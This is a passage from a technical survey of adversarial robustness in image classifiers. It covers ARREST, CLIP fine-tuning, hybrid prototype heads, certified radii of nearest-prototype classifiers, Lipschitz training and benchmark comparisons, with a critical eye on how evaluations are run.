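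- *A feature constraint.* A frozen copy of the original network supplies the features of the clean image, and the loss penalises the distance between these and the new network's features for the perturbed image.
- *Noisy replay.* If the new network's features for a clean image have turned too far from the original ones, by more than 30 degrees in the main setting, the program replaces the adversarial perturbation with random noise of the same maximum size. It does this only in the first ten passes.

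With $h$ for the feature extractor, $h_0$ for the frozen copy and $D$ for the same cosine-based distance as in the triplet loss, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{ARREST}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) + 50\, D\big(h(x+\delta),\, h_0(x)\big).$$

The second term pulls each training image towards its own target instead of a shared class prototype, so images of one class can stay as spread out as they were in the clean network. The next table shows what each part added on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

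| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.53% / 0% | 95.37% / 0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 84.71% / 44.19% | 87.14% / 44.04% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning only | 84.08% / 45.36% | 87.54% / 48.74% |
| With the feature constraint | 85.11% / 46.01% | 88.52% / 50.20% |
| With noisy replay | 85.52% / 45.29% | 88.94% / 48.63% |
| ARREST (all three) | 86.63% / 46.14% | 90.24% / 50.20% |

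In the ablation, fine-tuning alone did little for clean accuracy. The feature constraint raised clean and robust accuracy by about a point each. The full method improved clean accuracy by two to three points over fine-tuning alone and also improved robust accuracy. Copying logits or a map of where the network responds in the image gave lower clean and robust accuracy than copying the features.

The comparison with adversarial training from scratch is weaker evidence. The WideResNet baseline is the old network from Mądry and colleagues, trained with its own settings. For a ResNet-18, Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured 48.20% robust accuracy after ordinary adversarial training, compared with 46.14% for ARREST. ARREST's clean accuracy is about three points higher than that baseline's, and its robust accuracy is about two points lower.

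Suzuki and colleagues also report that the average cosine between a network's features and those of the original network was 0.26 after adversarial training from scratch and 0.90 with ARREST. They attribute the low value to the difference between clean and perturbed images, but two networks that start from different random weights can also have a low cosine because they store the same information in different entries of the feature vector. Comparing ARREST with fine-tuning alone, which gave 0.75, is more useful because both began from the same network.

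On the WideResNet, ARREST has 1.6 points more clean accuracy and 2.1 points more robust accuracy than TRADES at weight 1, so it also shifts the trade-off curve. Compared with the guidance method of Cui and colleagues, ARREST mostly moves along the curve, exchanging one kind of accuracy for the other. When Suzuki and colleagues tested that method's published network on CIFAR-10, it had 88.22% clean and 52.18% robust accuracy, which add up to 140.40, against 140.44 for ARREST. The exchange also appears on CIFAR-100, where ARREST has 73.05% clean and 24.32% robust accuracy, against 70.25% and 26.73% for the guided network.

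Suzuki and colleagues argue that ARREST has a larger advantage by measuring each method's distance from a curve fitted through published results. On CIFAR-10, ARREST scores 3.5 and the guided network scores 2.7. But the fit includes several older methods with about 90% clean accuracy and less than 40% robust accuracy. These methods lower the curve near ARREST, which increases ARREST's distance from it.

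ARREST also helped when training included extra unlabelled photographs, reaching 93.17% clean and 55.73% robust accuracy, compared with 91.62% and 54.81% for robust self-training. The feature constraint therefore seems to improve accuracy beyond what the extra images achieve, although the two training schedules differed.

### Text embeddings as prototypes

Models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learn from images paired with captions. An image encoder and a text encoder map both to vectors in a shared space, and a contrastive loss trains the encoders to give matching pairs a high cosine similarity. To classify photographs of cats and dogs, a user encodes phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. These text vectors are class prototypes of length 1, and a user only has to encode another phrase to add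 a class.

Perturbations can fool the image encoder as they fool other networks. In 2023, Mao and colleagues proposed text-guided adversarial fine-tuning, which keeps the text vectors $t_j$ fixed and trains the image encoder $\phi$ on perturbed images with

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, t_y)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, t_j)/\tau}}.$$

This is again the hypersphere embedding loss without a margin, with fixed prototypes. It needs labelled images, and it constrains the image vectors only through their cosines with the chosen phrases. The vectors may therefore lose differences that don't matter for these classes, such as those between breeds if the phrases mention only "dog". Clean accuracy on other tasks can then fall even if it doesn't fall on the fine-tuning classes.

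FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids labels and phrases altogether. It keeps a frozen copy $\phi_0$ of the original encoder and minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|^2.$$

As in ARREST, every image has its own target, the vector the encoder gave it before fine-tuning. If the encoder matched all these targets, it would keep its original clean predictions for any set of phrases. A finite network trained on a finite set of images misses some targets, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps its clean accuracy.

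Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, give a theoretical reason to keep clean and perturbed features close. Suppose the features have length 1 and the loss of the final classifier changes by at most $M_C$ per unit of distance between feature vectors. If clean and perturbed features have a cosine of at least $c$, they are at most $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so the attack can raise the loss by at most

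$$M_C\sqrt{2-2c}.$$

With $c = 0.98$ and $M_C = 3$, the increase is at most 0.6. If an image's correct class had a probability of 90%, that probability would then stay at or above about 50% under attack. Liu and colleagues connect $c$ to the adversarial contrastive loss, so that a low loss limits the damage an attack can do in a later task.

They use the result to protect a large model without fully retraining it. A smaller network, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs each image before the large model receives it. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images accurately and to minimize a contrastive loss on clean and perturbed features. Only the large model's last layer is then adapted to the task. Accurate reconstruction alone isn't enough, as Liu and colleagues show by constructing a case in which the average reconstruction error under attack is tiny but the classifier still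 fails because it is highly sensitive to the remaining error.

The theorem limits only the rise in loss caused by an attack. The clean loss can still increase if the features lose information that the task needs, and an autoencoder that blurs fine detail could remove such information.

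## Replacing the final layer with a distance rule, and certified radii

Adversarial training, contrastive losses and guidance all change what the feature extractor learns. Other methods keep a trained extractor and change the head, so that distances to prototypes decide the class instead of inner products. A recent design of this kind raised the measured robust accuracy of strong networks on CIFAR-10 but lowered their clean accuracy, which is the opposite of the intended remedy. One advantage of distance rules is that when a classifier compares images directly with prototypes, a short proof establishes how large a perturbation it can withstand. The proof fails once a deep network computes features first, and attempts to repair it have not yet produced a guarantee.

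### How strongly each head reacts to a change in the features

The case for a distance head starts from how much a single score changes when an attack shifts the feature vector $f$ by a small vector $e$. Relative to its original value, the inner product with a class vector $w$ changes by

$$\frac{|e \cdot w|}{|f \cdot w|} = \frac{\|e\|\,|\cos\gamma|}{\|f\|\,|\cos\theta|},$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between $e$ and $w$, and $\theta$ the angle between $f$ and $w$. The relative change in the distance $\|f - w\|$ is at most $\|e\| / \|f - w\|$.

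Suppose $f$ and $w$ both have length 10 and the cosine between them is 0.1. Their inner product is 10, and shifting $f$ by 1 in the direction of $w$ doubles it. The distance between them is 13.4, and the same shift changes it by at most 1, or 7.5%. In a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, a feature vector is normally almost perpendicular to most class vectors, so a linear head with many classes has many scores that a small shift can change by a large factor.

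But the predicted class depends on the differences between scores, so a score can double from 10 to 20 without changing the prediction if the correct class has 90. Adding 1,000 to every score of a linear head would make its relative changes tiny without altering any prediction. As shown earlier, when all prototypes have the same length, the two heads always predict the same class, however much their sensitivities differ. The sensitivity argument therefore doesn't establish that a distance head is harder to fool. The researchers who proposed the argument in 2026 acknowledge that it covers individual scores and doesn't settle the effect on the predicted class.

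### Hybrid prototypes

Their design, Hybrid Prototype Mixing (HPM), uses both kinds of head. It classifies a batch of images in four steps:

1. A linear head assigns each image in the batch to a class.
2. For each class, the program averages the features of the images assigned to it, which gives a batch prototype $b_j$.
3. A learned linear map combines $b_j$ with a dataset-level prototype $g_j$ into a hybrid prototype.
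4. Each image gets the class whose hybrid prototype is nearest to its features.

Training uses the correct labels to build the dataset-level prototypes as running averages. On CIFAR-10, each update keeps 98% of the old value and takes 2% from the current batch, so a batch's influence halves about every 34 updates.

The designers found that batch prototypes alone gave no real robustness. When the linear head assigns only one image to a class, the batch prototype is that image's own feature vector. The image is at distance zero from it, so the distance rule repeats the linear head's decision. This must happen often on ImageNet, because a batch of 64 images leaves at least 936 of the 1,000 classes empty and most of the others with a single image. The dataset-level prototypes are meant to give the distance rule information that an attack on the linear head can't change.

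HPM starts from a published, adversarially trained network. Its designers froze the pretrained weights and trained the new components on perturbed images, for one pass through the data on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The next table shows their results for four CIFAR-10 networks, each named after its paper's first author. The Bartoldson network, from a study of scaling, is the strongest.

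| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Original, clean / robust | With HPM, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson (2024) | 93.7% / 74.1% | 91.9% / 76.4% |
| Wang (2023) | 93.4% / 71.3% | 92.0% / 72.9% |
| Cui (2024) | 92.9% / 67.7% | 91.8% / 69.8% |
| Jia (2022) | 85.3% / 58.0% | 82.8% / 63.6% |

With HPM, every network lost 1.1 to 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.6 to 5.6 points of measured robust accuracy. If the robust figures are right, this is a better trade-off than TRADES at high weights, which lost about two points of clean accuracy for each point of robustness gained. Someone who wants the clean accuracy back would still have to give up robustness elsewhere.

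On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy hardly changed, and robust accuracy rose by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8 points. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the loss of clean accuracy varied between networks. The strongest network's clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 78.0% while its robust accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.6%. A smaller network lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.5 points of robust accuracy.

The designers also removed parts of HPM from the strongest ImageNet network:

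| Head, ImageNet | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear head | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Complete HPM | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Without dataset-level prototypes | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Without the learned mixing | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| Plain distance head | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Complete HPM, but with inner products | 73.1% | 55.3% |

A plain distance head lowered both clean and robust accuracy, the latter by 3.2 points. This counts against the idea that distances are inherently more robust. On CIFAR-100, a plain distance head raised one network's accuracy by 4.6 points under APGD on the cross-entropy loss. But that attack depends on the scale of the scores, which changes with the head, so the gain may not be real.

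The comparison doesn't include a linear head with the same extra training. HPM's fine-tuning uses a recent adversarial loss, which could also have improved an older network's original head. The oldest of the four CIFAR-10 networks gained the most, as one would expect if part of the benefit came from the fine-tuning.

### Predictions that depend on the rest of the batch

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a classifier computes its scores from one image, but HPM computes them from a whole batch. The class it assigns to an image can therefore change with the other images in the batch.

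For example, suppose the dataset-level prototypes are (4, 0) for "cat" and (0, 4) for "dog", and that the mixing step averages each with its batch prototype. One image in the batch has features (2.2, 2), and the linear head classifies it as a cat. The features of the cats in the batch, including this one, average (3, 1), so the hybrid cat prototype is (3.5, 0.5).

| Average of the batch's dogs | Hybrid dog prototype | Distance to cat | Distance to dog | Prediction |
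|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (0.5, 3.5) | 1.98 | 2.27 | Cat |
| (2, 2.6) | (1, 3.3) | 1.98 | 1.77 | Dog |

Only the dogs differ between the two rows, but the cat's class changes. The learned mixing may give the batch less weight than it has here, but any nonzero weight makes such changes possible.

An attacker who can submit other images to the same batch could therefore alter the prediction for an image without changing it, and limiting changes to that image would not prevent this. The measured accuracy may also depend on the order of the test images and on the batch size. In a batch of one, the batch prototype again gives the same prediction as the linear head. A report of robust accuracy for such a classifier needs to state the batch size and who controls the other images. Reshuffling the test batches would show how much the figures in the table depend on which images happen to share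 a batch.

### Attacking through substitutes

Standard attacks work badly on HPM because a tiny perturbation can make the linear head assign an image to another class, which changes the batch prototypes abruptly. Training gets around this by using the linear head's hard class assignments to compute the output and its class probabilities to compute the gradient. An attacker who uses this gradient can't reliably predict how the real network will respond, which is a form of gradient masking.

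The designers recognise this and don't rely on a direct gradient attack. They run AutoAttack's gradient methods on two surrogate models, then test the resulting images on the real network. One surrogate is the linear head alone, since fooling it moves the batch prototypes. The other is a smooth copy of HPM that weights every image by its class probabilities instead of assigning it to a single class. They also run Square Attack, which needs no gradients, on the real network.

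This test is more careful than those the early prototype defences received in their own papers, but it doesn't settle whether HPM's advantage of about two points is real. Adversarial images made for a substitute network sometimes fail on the real one, and each failure counts as robustness. The original networks, with ordinary linear heads, faced gradient attacks aimed directly at them, and that difference alone could explain HPM's advantage. Square Attack doesn't rule this out, because it is much weaker than a good gradient attack. It left the MMC network with 35.82% accuracy when the true accuracy under attack was zero.

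The designers report the lowest accuracy under any single attack as their final figure. AutoAttack is normally stricter and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools 20 of 100 images and another fools a different 20, the lowest accuracy is 80%, but only 60 images withstand both. To save computation, the designers also used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100. HPM's gain on the Bartoldson network is about 58 of 2,500 images. An independent attack that optimises a whole batch against the real network would better test whether that gain exists.

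### The certified radius of a nearest-prototype classifier

A proof avoids these difficulties because it covers every attack within a stated distance. The proof is especially simple for a nearest-prototype classifier when the prototypes are images and the classifier measures distances between pixel values.

Let $d^+$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and $d^-$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the triangle inequality limits how far each distance can move. The correct prototype is now at most $d^+ + \|\delta\|$ away, and every wrong prototype is still at least $d^- - \|\delta\|$ away. The prediction therefore can't change as long as $d^+ + \|\delta\| < d^- - \|\delta\|$, or

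$$\|\delta\| < r = \frac{d^- - d^+}{2}.$$

If the correct prototype is 4 away and the nearest wrong one is 7 away, the certified radius $r$ is 1.5. After a perturbation of length 1.4, the correct prototype is at most 5.4 away and every wrong one is at least 5.6 away.

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proved this for any distance that comes from a norm or a seminorm, which is slightly more general. The proof starts from a different quantity, the hypothesis margin, which is how far the prototypes could move without changing the image's class. This margin equals half the difference between the two distances and never exceeds the length of a successful perturbation. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that the bound requires only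 the triangle inequality, so it also holds for distances that don't come from a norm.

The certificate costs almost nothing to compute, since the classifier already knows both distances. It also explains why a triplet loss suits this kind of classifier. Training that lowers $d^+ - d^-$ raises the certified radius directly. Saralajew and his co-authors mostly used a scaled version from a classifier called generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ),

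$$L_{\text{GLVQ}} = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-},$$

which is negative when the image is classified correctly. For distances of 4 and 7 it is −0.27.

The radius can be far too cautious. With ordinary straight-line distance and one prototype on each side, the boundary is the plane halfway between the two prototypes. If the prototypes are $D$ apart, the exact distance from the image to that plane is

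$$\frac{(d^-)^2 - (d^+)^2}{2D} = \frac{d^- - d^+}{2} \cdot \frac{d^- + d^+}{D}.$$

The last fraction is never below 1, because the path from one prototype to the other through the image can't be shorter than the straight line between them. In the example, if the prototypes are 11 apart, the image lies on that line and both formulas give 1.5. If they are 5 apart, the exact distance is 3.3, more than twice the certified radius. Images rarely lie on the line between two prototypes, so the simple bound usually understates the protection.

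### Certified accuracy on digits and photographs

Saralajew and colleagues tested the certificate on digits and on CIFAR-10, measuring distance as the largest change to any pixel value. Their comparison included a prototype classifier trained with a cross-entropy loss (RSLVQ) and a neural network trained with interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that a perturbation can produce in each layer. The next table gives accuracy on clean images, accuracy under PGD, and certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that are correctly classified and provably stay so within the budget. The network's figures come from its original publication.

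| Classifier | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 96.34% / 83.61% / 79.42% | 40.65% / 20.46% / 20.38% |
| RSLVQ | 98.30% / 0.00% / none | 45.29% / 0.96% / none |
| Interval-trained network | 98.34% / 93.88% / 91.95% | 49.49% / 34.77% / 32.04% |

For GLVQ on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy measured by the attack and the robust accuracy guaranteed by the proof differ by only eight images in 10,000, so the true value is known almost exactly. Both its robust and clean accuracy are low, and its clean accuracy is less than half that of adversarially trained networks. Distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same thing, since two pictures of the same dog can differ at almost every pixel.

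RSLVQ also uses distances to prototypes but had practically no robustness, so a distance rule isn't enough by itself. The training loss also has to enlarge the margin. But RSLVQ differs in more than its loss, because it combines the distances to all prototypes of a class instead of using only the nearest.

The certificate can also help detect attacks. If an image's certified radius exceeds the attacker's budget, the model predicts the same class for every image within that budget, so the image can't be the product of a successful attack. A system could reject all other images. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, this rule would catch every successful attack but also reject about 20% of ordinary digits.

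Voráček and Hein replaced the cautious radius with exact distances. For straight-line distance, they computed these by solving small optimisation problems, and they also took into account that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The average certified radius of their own MNIST classifier was 0.39 with the simple formula and 1.99 when computed exactly. They also re-examined the GLVQ model of Saralajew and colleagues at a perturbation length of 1.58 and found a robust accuracy of 67.1%, where the original certificate had guaranteed only 34.4%. A perturbation of that length could change ten pixels by half the full range each, or all 784 pixels by about 14 stored levels each.

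They then trained prototypes to maximise a tighter bound, which gave 97.3% clean and 73.0% robust accuracy at the same length. Using every training image as a prototype gave 96.9% clean and 47.3% robust accuracy. The best neural network with a comparable guarantee had 97.0% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 81.9%, so the prototype classifier's stronger guarantee doesn't necessarily mean it is more robust. Neural networks did clearly better against changes limited per pixel. On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3, they reached 93.1% certified accuracy, compared with 78.7% for the prototype classifier.

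On digits, these classifiers are almost as accurate as standard networks, so they avoid the usual sacrifice in clean accuracy. To do better on photographs, Voráček and Hein used LPIPS, a distance between feature vectors from a fixed neural network that agrees better with people's judgements of similarity. This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 80.3%, and they certified 40.5% of test images within a radius in LPIPS distance. A ResNet-50 trained against LPIPS attacks had 71.6% clean accuracy and only 9.8% accuracy under attack.

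The guarantee didn't extend to ordinary pixel budgets. Under empirical attacks, the same classifier's accuracy was 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255.

### Why a deep feature extractor voids the certificate

An unconstrained extractor can turn a tiny change in the image into a large one in the latent space, so a certified radius in the latent space gives no guarantee for the image.

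The margin result of Khan and colleagues repairs this by limiting how much the extractor $\phi$ magnifies changes, and its proof is short. Suppose that, around an image $x$, the extractor satisfies

$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\| \leq L\,\|\delta\|$$

for some number $L$, and that the head's prediction stays the same within a distance $r$ of $\phi(x)$. If the perturbation has length at most $r/L$, the features move by at most $L \cdot r/L = r$, so the prediction stays the same. The certified radius in the image is therefore $r/L$.

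With $r = 1.5$ and $L = 10$, the certified radius is 0.15. The usual budget allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image to change by up to eight levels, which gives a perturbation of length up to 1.74. Covering that budget with the same $r$ would require $L$ below 0.87. Lowering $L$ also tends to shrink the distances between features, and therefore $r$.

### Three heads with and without a Lipschitz penalty

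Khan and colleagues tried to keep $L$ small during training. For each training image $x_i$, the program adds random noise to make a neighbour $y_i$ and penalises the network if the features move too far. This is the Lipschitz loss,

$$L_{\text{Lip}} = \sum_i \max\!\Big(0,\; \|\phi(x_i) - \phi(y_i)\|^2 - L^2\|x_i - y_i\|^2\Big),$$

which they add to cross-entropy with a weight of 10. The target for $L$ was 0.032. The method needs one extra pass through the network for each image, whereas adversarial training needs many.

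They trained small convolutional networks with and without the penalty, froze them, and compared three heads on the same features. These were the linear head from training, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which seeks the widest margin between classes, and GLVQ with one prototype per class. Each GLVQ prototype is an image that passes through the frozen extractor, so a person can look at it. The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The clean accuracies below are averages over five splits of the training data.

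| Head | Penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 98.24% | 78.97% | 73.20% |
| SVM | No | 98.34% | 78.79% | 78.14% |
| GLVQ | No | 97.82% | 79.18% | 76.40% |
| Linear | Yes | 98.36% | 76.31% | 65.19% |
| SVM | Yes | 98.46% | 76.82% | 68.35% |
| GLVQ | Yes | 98.09% | 76.49% | 67.19% |

The choice of head made little difference to clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and eight to ten on Imagenette, but raised it slightly on MNIST. This fits the familiar pattern of clean accuracy falling on photographs but hardly at all on digits. Part of the drop on Imagenette may come from slower learning, since all networks trained for the same 50 passes.

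The penalty helped most on digits. Under PGD with a budget of 0.2, GLVQ with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy, while all three heads without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, GLVQ with the penalty was the most robust of the six combinations under FGSM and PGD. On Imagenette, it was the most robust under FGSM at larger budgets, but the SVM with the penalty did better under PGD.

Khan and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the class. The table gives the average length of the perturbations it found for GLVQ.

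| GLVQ head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| With penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |

The penalty almost doubled the perturbation an attacker needed on digits. It made no difference on CIFAR-10, and the gain on Imagenette was within the variation between splits. The perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 had a length about a ninth of the 1.74 produced by changing every pixel value by 8/255, the usual budget. This suggests that little robustness would remain at that budget.

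The choice of head affected robustness more consistently than the penalty did. Even without the penalty, GLVQ withstood attacks better than the linear head and the SVM on the same features. It is uncertain whether the penalty helped those two heads on photographs. Khan and colleagues report an advantage at small attack budgets on CIFAR-10 in their results, but they say in their discussion that the two heads did no better with the penalty than without it.

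GLVQ's lead is surprising, because a linear head could draw the same boundaries as a distance head with one prototype per class. The advantage must come from where training places those boundaries, or from the attacks. FGSM and PGD maximised the GLVQ loss against GLVQ and cross-entropy against the other two, so they weren't guaranteed to be equally strong. The Carlini–Wagner attack also needed larger perturbations against GLVQ, which supports a real advantage, but its results varied considerably between runs. Rewriting the GLVQ head as the equivalent linear head and running AutoAttack on all six models would give a fairer comparison. Khan and colleagues left AutoAttack for future work.

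### Why the penalty gives no certificate

Dividing a margin by 0.032 would give a certified radius only if the extractor met that limit, and it often didn't. The next table shows how often the sampled pairs of training images and noisy neighbours exceeded the limit, and the average factor by which the extractor magnified the noise.

| Dataset | Weight of penalty | Pairs over the limit | Average magnification | Clean accuracy |
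|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

At the weight used in the experiments, almost every CIFAR-10 pair exceeded the limit. At a weight of 100, 40% still exceeded it, and clean accuracy fell by another 8.5 points. On Imagenette, the higher weight more than halved clean accuracy.

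Even if every sampled pair stayed within the limit, the samples would not certify a radius, because random noise seldom points in the direction an attacker would choose. Suppose an extractor magnified changes in one direction of the image by a factor of 4 and ignored all others. In 3,072 dimensions, only about 1.4% of the length of random noise typically lies along any given direction, so the average measured magnification would be about 0.06. That is less than the 0.081 measured on CIFAR-10, but an attacker who knew the direction could achieve 4. The samples also lie around training images, while a certificate would have to hold around test images. Khan and colleagues therefore call their method's robustness empirical and claim no certified radius.

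They also warn about an error in preliminary runs with a limit of $L = 1$, where the attack's objective included the Lipschitz loss as well as the classification loss. The two goals conflicted, and the networks looked much more robust than they were. *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, April 2026) had reported better robustness with the same limit, using FGSM as the only attack. In the later experiments, limits above about 0.7 had practically no effect on training, so there is little reason to credit the April gains to the Lipschitz penalty, whether or not those runs contained the same error.

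## How the gains compare with weight averaging, more data and larger models

Adv-DPNP, which combines class prototypes with adversarial training, raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100, and its robust accuracy by a point or less. Unless stated otherwise, robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, averaging the weights of an ordinary adversarially trained network gives similar results without prototypes. Generated training images and larger networks raise clean and robust accuracy much further.

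### Small networks without extra images

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average for testing. In a typical version, each update adds 99.9% of the old average to 0.1% of the current weights, which evens out the fluctuations of single training steps.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues collected results for weight averaging and ten other methods. The next table compares two of these and their own best variant with the results from Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, listing clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second. The 2021 method in the fourth row adds distillation, in which a network learns to copy another network's output probabilities. The variant in the last row builds on an existing method that already averages weights, with changes that include weaker perturbations for boundary images. PreActResNet-18 is a ResNet-18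 with its layers in a slightly different order.

| Method | Network | CIFAR-10 | Mean | CIFAR-100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 83.78% / 48.20% | 66.0 | 57.91% / 24.98% | 41.4 |
| Adv-DPNP | ResNet-18 | 84.63% / 49.18% | 66.9 | 59.77% / 25.39% | 42.6 |
| Weight averaging | PreActResNet-18 | 83.50% / 49.89% | 66.7 | 57.26% / 25.83% | 41.5 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | PreActResNet-18 | 84.06% / 49.82% | 66.9 | 57.17% / 25.66% | 41.4 |
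| Robust Alignment, best variant | PreActResNet-18 | 82.76% / 51.65% | 67.2 | 56.92% / 28.08% | 42.5 |

On CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP and the 2021 method have almost the same mean. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP is about a point ahead of both weight-averaging rows and level with Robust Alignment.

The two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained for 110 passes through the data and didn't test any of the methods in the last three rows. Wang and colleagues trained their best variant for 200 passes. For the other methods, they took the best figures from the original papers, a later paper and their own runs, which favours those methods slightly.

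Comparing each method with the ordinary adversarial training baseline in its own paper avoids most of these differences. Adv-DPNP raised the mean by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. The basic version of Robust Alignment, which uses a ResNet-18 and no weight averaging, raised it by 1.0 and 1.3 points. The gains are about the same size, although Robust Alignment does not use prototypes.

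RobustBench, the public leaderboard, lists an older ResNet-18, from 2022, with 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher on both measures than every row in the table. Its CIFAR-100 entry has 65.45% clean accuracy, almost six points more than Adv-DPNP, and 27.67% robust accuracy. The network used no extra data, and its method centres on data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Neither paper includes it in its comparison.

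### Differences of less than a point

Wang and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 three times, and the results typically varied by about 0.1 to 0.4 points. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 0.8 points between single runs of two methods about once in twenty comparisons.

By that standard, Adv-DPNP's gains over adversarial training on CIFAR-10, 0.85 points clean and 0.98 robust, are just large enough to take seriously, and the evidence is stronger because both accuracies rose. On CIFAR-100, the clean gain of 1.86 points is well beyond the usual variation, but the robust gain of 0.41 could easily be chance.

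Differences between papers must be larger to be meaningful, because training settings also vary. Ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has a mean of 66.0 in the study by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues and 64.8 in the one by Wang and colleagues. This 1.2-point gap is more than twice the largest difference among the last four rows of the table, so the table isn't enough to rank those methods on CIFAR-10.

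### What an average can hide

The mean weights clean and robust accuracy equally, so it can hide a large difference in robustness. In Wang and colleagues' collection of methods, MMA has 60.60% clean and 18.40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, while AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images, has 54.10% and 25.16%. Their means are nearly the same, at 39.5% and 39.6%, but MMA classifies about a quarter fewer attacked images correctly.

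Wang and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$,

$$\frac{2CR}{C+R},$$

which is low whenever either accuracy is low. For MMA it is 28.2 and for AWP 34.3. Near any given pair of values, one point of robust accuracy changes this score as much as $(C/R)^2$ points of clean accuracy. That is about three clean points for the CIFAR-10 networks in the table and about five for those on CIFAR-100.

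The ranking on CIFAR-100 depends on whether methods are scored by plain or harmonic mean. Adv-DPNP has the highest plain mean in the table, by less than 0.1 points, but its harmonic mean is 35.6, the same as for weight averaging and two points below Robust Alignment's 37.6. The choice between Adv-DPNP and Robust Alignment also depends on how much robustness one would trade for clean accuracy. Someone who mostly cares about ordinary images would still prefer Adv-DPNP, which has almost three points more clean accuracy.

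Tuning a method's existing settings can also raise its average of clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on stability in TRADES from 1 to 3, the average of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under PGD rose from 65.8 to 66.7. At a weight of 5, it fell to 66.2. The increase from 1 to 3 raised the average as much as Adv-DPNP did on CIFAR-10, only by moving to a better point on the same trade-off curve.

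To draw the full curve, researchers would train each method several times with different loss weights or perturbation budgets and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, that method is better however someone weighs clean accuracy against robustness. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the clean accuracy required. Single points don't show how robust a weight-averaged network would be at Adv-DPNP's clean accuracy, which is 84.6% on CIFAR-10 and 59.8% on CIFAR-100. The most informative comparison would also include Adv-DPNP with weight averaging, since the two can be combined.

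### Generated images and larger networks

The gains from more data are much larger. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. The model they used takes only about 20 steps and produces more realistic images than the older type used in earlier work.

The next table shows results from RobustBench for networks trained with generated CIFAR-10 images. The first three come from Gowal and colleagues (2021), the next two from Wang, Pang and colleagues, and the last two from a 2024 study of scaling. The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic network.

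| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million (2021) | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million (2021) | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% |
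| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

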